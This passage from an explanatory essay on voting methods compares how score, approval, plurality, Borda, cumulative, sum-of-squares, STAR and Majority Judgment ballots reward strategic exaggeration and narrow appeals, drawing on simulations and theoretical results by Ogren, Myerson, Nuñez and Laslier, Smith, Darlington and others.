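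2. In such an electorate, people who are readier to approve candidates have more influence than people who are choosier.
3. A voter can therefore gain influence by approving more candidates, and strategic voters do so.
4. As they do, the voters on the verge of approving a candidate are people with a cooler view of that candidate, and the peak moves towards the centre.
5. If most voters approve nearly everyone, they gain by becoming choosier, and the peak moves towards the centre from the other side.

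Fishburn and Brams's count of separated pairs supports the third step when all ties are about equally likely. With two clear contenders, this effect almost disappears, but the peak should still be near the centre because, under the Leader Rule, the top two in a close race each have the support of about half the electorate. If voters are sorted by how much they prefer one contender to the other, those about to switch are therefore in the middle.

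Real voters may not adjust this way. Ogren also simulated elections in which 29 percent of voters, chosen at random, always supported only their favourite, and approval's peak stayed in roughly the same place. In the 2025 St. Louis mayoral primary, most voters approved only one candidate. If they did so mainly out of habit, candidates' incentives were closer to those under plurality voting, but if their favourite was one of the leaders and they approved only one candidate for that reason, the voters worth persuading were still those torn between the leaders.

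When all the simulated voters use polls, the methods differ much less. Plurality still has the highest peak, but its candidates gain far more than before by appealing to opposed voters, presumably because many of those voters now choose between the two strongest candidates instead of backing a favourite. Ogren warns that this probably makes plurality look better than it should. His nudges leave the polls unchanged, so the results leave out what a candidate gains by looking stronger in them, and under plurality that gain comes mainly from supporters.

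### How uneven the incentives are

Ogren summarizes each curve with one number, the *earth mover's distance from uniformity*. This is the share of the incentive that would have to move to make the curve flat, multiplied by the distance it would have to move. A flat curve scores 0. If all the incentive were spread evenly over voters in the favourable half, the score would be 0.25. If it were spread evenly over the middle half, the score would be 0.125, because the excess would have less far to move.

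The table gives the scores for voters who ignore polls. In STAR Voting, voters score candidates from 0 to 5, and the same ballots then decide a runoff between the two highest-scoring candidates.

| Method | 3 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| Instant runoff | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| Approval | below 0.114 | below 0.172 |
| STAR | 0.080 | 0.028 |

Ogren graphs approval voting's score but does not print the values. He reports that it is lower than instant runoff's for every number of candidates and rises as more candidates run. One likely reason for the rise is that a voter's cutoff for approval depends partly on how much she likes the candidates on average. Half a point of extra liking for one candidate raises that average by a sixth of a point when there are three candidates, but by only a twentieth when there are ten. With more candidates, an opponent who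 softens towards one of them is therefore less likely to stop approving that candidate's main rival.

Ogren got nearly the same curves with 720 voters, and similar ones with simpler models in which voters prefer the candidates nearest to them on two or three issues. But with independent random utilities, approval's peak became as sharp as plurality's and moved well to the favourable side, because a line at 0.4 is too strict for that model. Ogren says the mean-utility rule would move the peak back to the centre.

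How voters are sorted matters more. When Ogren sorted them by how far a candidate stood above or below their average, without equalising the spread of their utilities, the methods looked much more alike and only plurality kept a fairly sharp peak. He prefers the main sorting because a poor one blurs real differences, and sorting at random would make every method look perfectly even. That is a fair reason, but it means the height of approval's peak partly reflects how precisely the sorting identifies voters near the line.

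His list of simulated methods doesn't include plain Score Voting, although an appendix about people who support only their favourite mentions it once as one of the methods with more even incentives than instant runoff. The case that honest score ballots spread incentives evenly therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic above. STAR's low scores are consistent with that case, but they also reflect the runoff. His STAR voters also don't always give their last choice a 0. He notes that if they did, as honest voters do here, STAR's peak would lie somewhat towards the opposed side.

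### How narrow an appeal can win

Candidates can also choose between pleasing a small group a lot and pleasing most people a little. In *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, Myerson (1999) explains political scientist Gary Cox's result on how much each voting method rewards narrow appeals. Suppose there are only two policies, Left and Right, voters take all the candidates equally seriously, and every candidate supports Right. Cox's threshold is the largest share of Left voters that all the candidates can safely ignore.

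Under plurality with five candidates, a candidate who switches to Left gets every Left vote while the other four split the rest, so just over one fifth of the vote is enough to win. Under Approval Voting, Left voters approve only the candidate who switched and Right voters approve the other four, so the candidate who switched needs more than half the voters, however many candidates are running. The same is true under Score Voting, even if everyone is honest, because each voter sees only two kinds of candidate and gives one kind the top score and the other the bottom score.

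Myerson applies the threshold to promises of money. The winner has a budget of 1 euro per voter, which can go to individuals or pay for a public good. Suppose the public good is worth 3 euros to each voter and four of five candidates promise it. Under plurality, the fifth can win by promising 4 euros each to a quarter of the voters, because the other four candidates split the remaining votes and get 18.75 percent each. Under Approval or Score Voting, the same promise loses by 75 percent to 25. The fifth candidate would need a majority to win, but the budget gives a bare majority slightly less than 2 euros each, which is less than the public good is worth to them.

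## How other ballot limits and counting rules change the incentive

Plurality rewards narrow appeals because voters can mark only one candidate. Ballot limits also determine how a strategic voter exaggerates. In any method that adds up points, her expected gain is the sum of the scores she gives, each multiplied by that candidate's *g*, the value to her of giving them one more point. For the voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0, *g* is 1.8 for A, 0.9 for B, −2.3 for C and −0.4 for D under the earlier close-race probabilities. A different method could change which races are close, but holding her beliefs fixed isolates the ballot's effect.

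| What the ballot limits | Honest ballot | Best ballot | Honest gain as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each score, from 0 to 10 | (10, 7, 4, 0) | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 56% |
| The total, at most 10 points | (4.8, 3.3, 1.9, 0) | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 40% |
| The scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, each used once | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 0, 1) | 72% |
| The sum of the squared scores, at most 100 | (6.4, 2.4, −1.7, −7.1) | (5.8, 2.9, −7.5, −1.3) | 66% |

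The first row is Score Voting, where points for A don't use up points for B.

### A fixed budget of points

Cumulative voting gives each voter a number of points, here 10, to divide among the candidates. A point for A is worth 1.8 to our voter and a point for B only 0.9, so she should give all 10 to A.

Honest voters have less influence relative to strategic voters here than under Score Voting. Between A and B, an honest split has a weight of 1.4, while a ballot that puts everything on one of them has a weight of 10. Under Score Voting, an honest ballot would have a weight of 3, compared with the same 10 for a strategic one.

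Nuñez and Laslier prove that cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to plurality, using the same theorem that shows Score Voting is equivalent to Approval Voting. With 2 points and three candidates, the ballot (1, 1, 0) is not extremal because it lies halfway between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Neither is (1, 0, 0), which lies halfway between (2, 0, 0) and abstaining. Apart from abstaining, the only extremal ballots give all the points to one candidate, which is the same as a plurality vote worth 2 points instead of 1.

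Cumulative voting therefore depends on voters' expectations, as plurality does. Nuñez and Laslier also prove that, if no voter is indifferent between two candidates, any candidate except one who would lose every two-way contest can win in some equilibrium. Suppose that in the 55 to 45 election between A and B, everyone expects the race to be between B and C. All 100 voters prefer B to C, so they all put their points on B. B wins with 1,000 points and A gets none, although 55 voters prefer A to B. Score ballots would upset this equilibrium. A's supporters would give 10 to both A and B, the next poll would show A as B's rival, and A's supporters would then stop supporting B.

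In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl list cumulative voting among the remedies that "badly misfire" in correcting majority rule's neglect of strong preferences. The equivalence suggests one reason, since strategic voters cast the same kind of ballot whether their preferences are strong or weak. Loosening the budget further doesn't make ballots reflect intensity either. Nuñez and Laslier show that a points method with a cap on each score eventually becomes equivalent to Approval Voting as more kinds of ballot are allowed.

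### A forced ranking

Under the Borda count, voters rank the four candidates, who get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in that order. Our voter should rank them in order of *g*, which is A, B, D, C. She prefers C to D, but she has to give one of them a point, and a point for C hurts her more because C is in more of the likely close races. Under Score Voting she would give both 0, which hides her preference without reversing it.

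The reversal can go much further. Smith gives an example in which five candidates are polling in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a voter's utilities for them are 40, 60, 25, 75 and 10. Her honest scores are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0, but her best scores are 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2. E, whom she likes least, gets more points than A and C, and her favourite, D, gets fewer than B.

This is dangerous when everyone does it. Suppose three equal camps favour A, B and C, and nobody thinks D has a chance, because everybody considers D the worst. Voters expect no near-tie involving D, so D's *g* is zero for every voter, while the two rivals of her favourite have negative *g*. Each voter therefore gives 3 points to her favourite and 2 to D, and splits the last two places between the rivals at random. With 33 voters in each camp, D wins with 198 points to about 132 for each of the others. Smith writes that Kiribati, by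 his account the only country whose government used the Borda count, ran into problems of this kind at once and switched to plurality.

Honest Borda ballots also leave much of their weight unused between the contenders. In an example by Darlington, everyone considers A and B the best of six candidates, and 55 percent of voters prefer A. An honest ballot puts A and B one point apart. A supporter of B who moves A to last place puts them five points apart, so 2.7 percent of the electorate can overturn A's lead by doing this. Overturning the lead in the 55 to 45 score election took about 4.3 percent.

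The forced ranking does not make voters' influence more equal. Every voter assigns the same set of points, but an exaggerator still has five times an honest voter's weight in the contest that decides the winner.

### A fixed sum of squares

One of the points methods Smith lists allows negative scores and requires the squares of a voter's scores to add up to a fixed number, here 100. The higher a candidate's score already is, the more of the 100 the next point uses. Raising a score from 0 to 1 uses 1, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

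On the best ballot, the last bit of budget yields the same gain whichever score it goes to. Raising a score slightly uses budget in proportion to the score and brings a gain in proportion to *g*, so the scores must be proportional to *g*. For our voter, the scores are 5.8, 2.9, −7.5 and −1.3. The values of *g* always add up to zero, because each possible tie adds to one candidate's *g* exactly what it subtracts from the other's, so the scores do too, apart from rounding.

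The best ballot is the allowed ballot that lies furthest in the direction of *g*. With separate limits on each score, the allowed ballots form a box, and the furthest point is normally a corner, so small differences in opinion disappear from a score ballot. The sum-of-squares ballots form a sphere, which has no corners, so a small change in *g* makes a small change in the scores. No ballot on the sphere is an average of others, so the argument that reduces Score Voting to Approval Voting doesn't apply.

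When all ties are equally likely, *g* is proportional to a candidate's utility minus the voter's average utility, so her best ballot is the honest one, (6.4, 2.4, −1.7, −7.1). Under score voting, her honest ballot was worth only 84 percent as much as her best one.

The voter has a reason to exaggerate again when polls show that only A and B can tie. All the other candidates then have a *g* of zero, and she should vote (7.07, −7.07, 0, 0). Smith derives this ballot from his bell-curve model and notes that the winner will usually be the same as under strategic plurality. The exaggerated ballot has a weight of 14.1 between A and B, compared with 4.1 for the honest one, so an exaggerator has about three and a half times the influence of an honest voter. That ratio is slightly higher than under Score Voting.

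The voter can also lose the safety of supporting her favourite, which Score Voting gives her. Suppose A is her favourite but only B and C can tie, so A's *g* is zero and B's is positive. A score voter can give 10 to both A and B, but with a points budget, a forced ranking or a sum of squares, she does best by placing B above A. Smith states as a theorem that, among points methods that treat all candidates alike, only those whose extremal ballots are the approval ballots never reward placing another candidate above the favourite. This is too strong, because if each voter marks one candidate to lose a point, nobody has a reason to mark her favourite, who always shares the top score on her ballot.

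### Equal say as equal variance

Philosophers have proposed the same rescaling for a different purpose. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask how to put different people's utilities on one scale, and how someone unsure which moral theory is right can compare the theories' verdicts. They compare two ways of meeting a "principle of equal say". Range normalisation gives everyone the same distance between best and worst, as an honest score ballot does. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so the average squared distance from the mean is the same for everyone. Cotton-Barratt had already argued for variance normalisation in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). An honest sum-of-squares ballot applies it to the candidates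 in an election.

The main objection to range normalisation is that it favours voters who see only two levels of quality. Suppose one voter's utilities for four candidates are 10, 10, 0 and 0, and another's are 10, 5, 5 and 0. If a ballot's weight is the sum of the score differences between all six pairs of candidates, their score ballots have weights of 40 and 30. Equalising the variance instead changes the ballots to (5, 5, −5, −5) and (7.1, 0, 0, −7.1), which have weights of 40 and 42.4.

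In the paper's own, starker example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism that caps how good or bad an outcome can be at ten billion lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as wrong on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

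MacAskill and colleagues formalise equal say in two ways. Variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under both, but range normalisation does so under only one, so they tentatively prefer variance normalisation.

The proposal would make influence more equal among voters who know little about each other's intentions, as in many professional societies. On Fishburn and Brams's 0 to 1 utility scale, when all ties are equally likely, the two-level voter above gains twice as much from her best approval ballot as the other voter gains from theirs. With sum-of-squares ballots, she gains 1.4 times as much.

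The sum-of-squares rule, however, makes honest ballots more sensitive to which candidates run. An honest score ballot changes only when a new candidate is better or worse than all the others, but every new candidate changes the variance. If two candidates with no chance of winning and a utility of 0 enter our voter's race, her honest weight between A and B falls from 4.1 to 3.1 under the sum-of-squares rule but stays at 3 under Score Voting.

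MacAskill and colleagues also show that rescaling separately for each decision can produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. They prefer to rescale once, over all the choices a person might ever face. An election can't do that, because voters score only the candidates who are running. With two candidates, sum-of-squares ballots differ only in which candidate they favor, so the rule becomes majority voting, which produces such a cycle in the electorate of 40, 35 and 25 voters.

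### Adding a runoff

STAR Voting uses a score ballot with a 0 to 5 scale and adds a runoff between the two highest-scoring candidates. In the runoff, each ballot counts as one full vote for the finalist it scores higher, and a ballot that scores both equally counts for neither.

In the 55 to 45 election, five exaggerators were enough to elect B under Score Voting, but they would not change the result under STAR. A and B reach the runoff whatever those five do, and A wins it by 55 to 45. A voter who scores the finalists 5 and 4 has as much influence in the runoff as one who scores them 5 and 0.

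The ballot that is best under Score Voting can also hurt a voter in the runoff. If our voter scores A and B at 5 and C and D at 0, she has no vote in a runoff between A and B. Lowering B to 4 gives up a fifth of her support for B in the first count, but guarantees her a full vote if A and B meet. She therefore has a reason to push scores to the ends of the scale for the first count, but also to score any two possible finalists differently for the runoff. Wolk and colleagues test a compromise in which voters use 5, 4, 1 and 0, which exaggerates their preferences without reversing their order.

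The values of *g* don't determine how far she should go, because they measure near-ties for first place. In STAR's first count, the near-tie that matters is usually for second place, and exaggeration can help a voter a lot there. Suppose 55 voters have honest scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and 45 have 0, 5, 4 and 0. The totals are 275 for A, 445 for B and 345 for C, so B and C reach the runoff and B wins. But if 24 of A's supporters lower C from 3 to 0, C's total drops to 273, and A reaches the runoff instead and beats B 55 to 45. Under Score Voting, at least 43 of A's supporters would have to exaggerate to elect A.

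Wolk and colleagues measured such incentives in 10,000 simulated elections, each with 101 voters and six candidates. For each strategy, they took a group of voters who might use it and changed their ballots one at a time, starting with those who had the most to gain, until the winner changed. They then calculated how much better off this left the voter whose ballot changed the winner. A value of 100 percent would mean that the strategy was certain to replace an average candidate with that voter's favourite.

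| Method | Most rewarding strategy | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Vote for a stronger candidate than the favourite | 14% |
| Approval | Draw the line between the two most popular candidates | 10% |
| Approval with a runoff | The same | 3% |
| Instant runoff | Rank a stronger candidate above the favourite | 3% |
| STAR | Raise scores, keeping the honest order | 2% |

On average, no tested strategy helped the voters who used it under a Condorcet method. Adding a runoff to Approval Voting, without changing the ballot, reduced the figure from 10 to 3 percent.

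The 2 percent for STAR understates the total reward for exaggerating. Wolk and colleagues compared each strategy with either honest ballots or ballots that took polls into account, whichever did better. For STAR the poll-based ballots did better, and they already contain more 5s and 0s than honest ones, so the 2 percent is only the reward for exaggerating beyond that.

Wolk and her co-authors didn't test plain Score Voting. Equal Vote, the coalition she directs, gives a rough comparison on its website, based on earlier simulations by her co-author Quinn. Under plurality, strategic voting helped 17 times as often as it backfired. The ratio was 3 to 1 for instant runoff and about 1 to 1 for STAR. Equal Vote calls Score Voting five times better than plurality, which would put it a little above 3 to 1. These ratios don't measure how much a strategy gains when it works.

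STAR makes voters' influence more equal only in the last step, where everyone who scores the finalists differently has one vote. That step ignores how strongly voters prefer one finalist to the other. In the election that B won by 890 points to 730 because B's supporters had more at stake, STAR would elect A by 55 votes to 45. In Ogren's simulations, STAR did better than Approval Voting at spreading candidates' incentives across the electorate.

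### Median grades

Majority Judgment, devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, elects the candidate with the highest median grade. Changing a grade moves the median only if the grade crosses it, so some voters lose nothing by grading honestly. Suppose the medians for A, B, C and D are 6, 5, 6 and 2. Our voter's honest grades of 10, 7, 4 and 0 are already above the medians of the candidates she wants to help, A and B, and below those of the candidates she wants to stop, C and D. Changing her grades to 10, 10, 0 and 0 would have no effect.

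If B's median were 8, though, her honest 7 would count against B, and a 10 would count in B's favour. She can't know the medians exactly before the election. When C is B's serious rival, a 10 for B and a 0 for C can only help her, so she still has an incentive to exaggerate, even if doing so turns out to be unnecessary.

In Darlington's simulated race, this protection covered only 80 of B's 448 supporters, those who rated B above B's median and A below A's. The other 368 could help B by exaggerating, because 198 rated both candidates above their medians and 170 rated both below. It took 14 exaggerators to elect B, compared with 9 under Score Voting.

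A mild honest preference has a small weight under Score Voting but often has none under median grading, while an exaggerated one can count. A voter who grades both candidates above both medians, or both below, could swap her two grades without changing either median. Darlington drew 100,000 random pairs of candidates and found that about 40 percent of voters were in this position on average. When the two candidates were very similar, the share could approach 99 percent.

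Darlington gives an extreme example of this with grades from 1 to 6. Of 99 voters, 49 grade A at 2 and B at 1, another 49 grade A at 6 and B at 5, and the last voter grades A at 3 and B at 4. A's median is 3 and B's is 4, so B wins although 98 voters prefer A. Darlington reports that Balinski and Laraki dismiss such cases as contrived. The electorate is certainly unlikely, and a single voter from the second group could elect A by lowering B from 5 to 1, but that would be exaggeration, which median grades were supposed to make pointless.

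If everyone takes that advice and uses only the top and bottom grades, Majority Judgment elects the candidate Approval Voting would elect from the same ballots. Each candidate's median is then either the top or the bottom grade, so many candidates are likely to tie. Majority Judgment breaks a tie by lining up each candidate's grades from best to worst and finding the place nearest the middle where one candidate beats all the others. With only two grades in use, that candidate is always the one with the most top grades.
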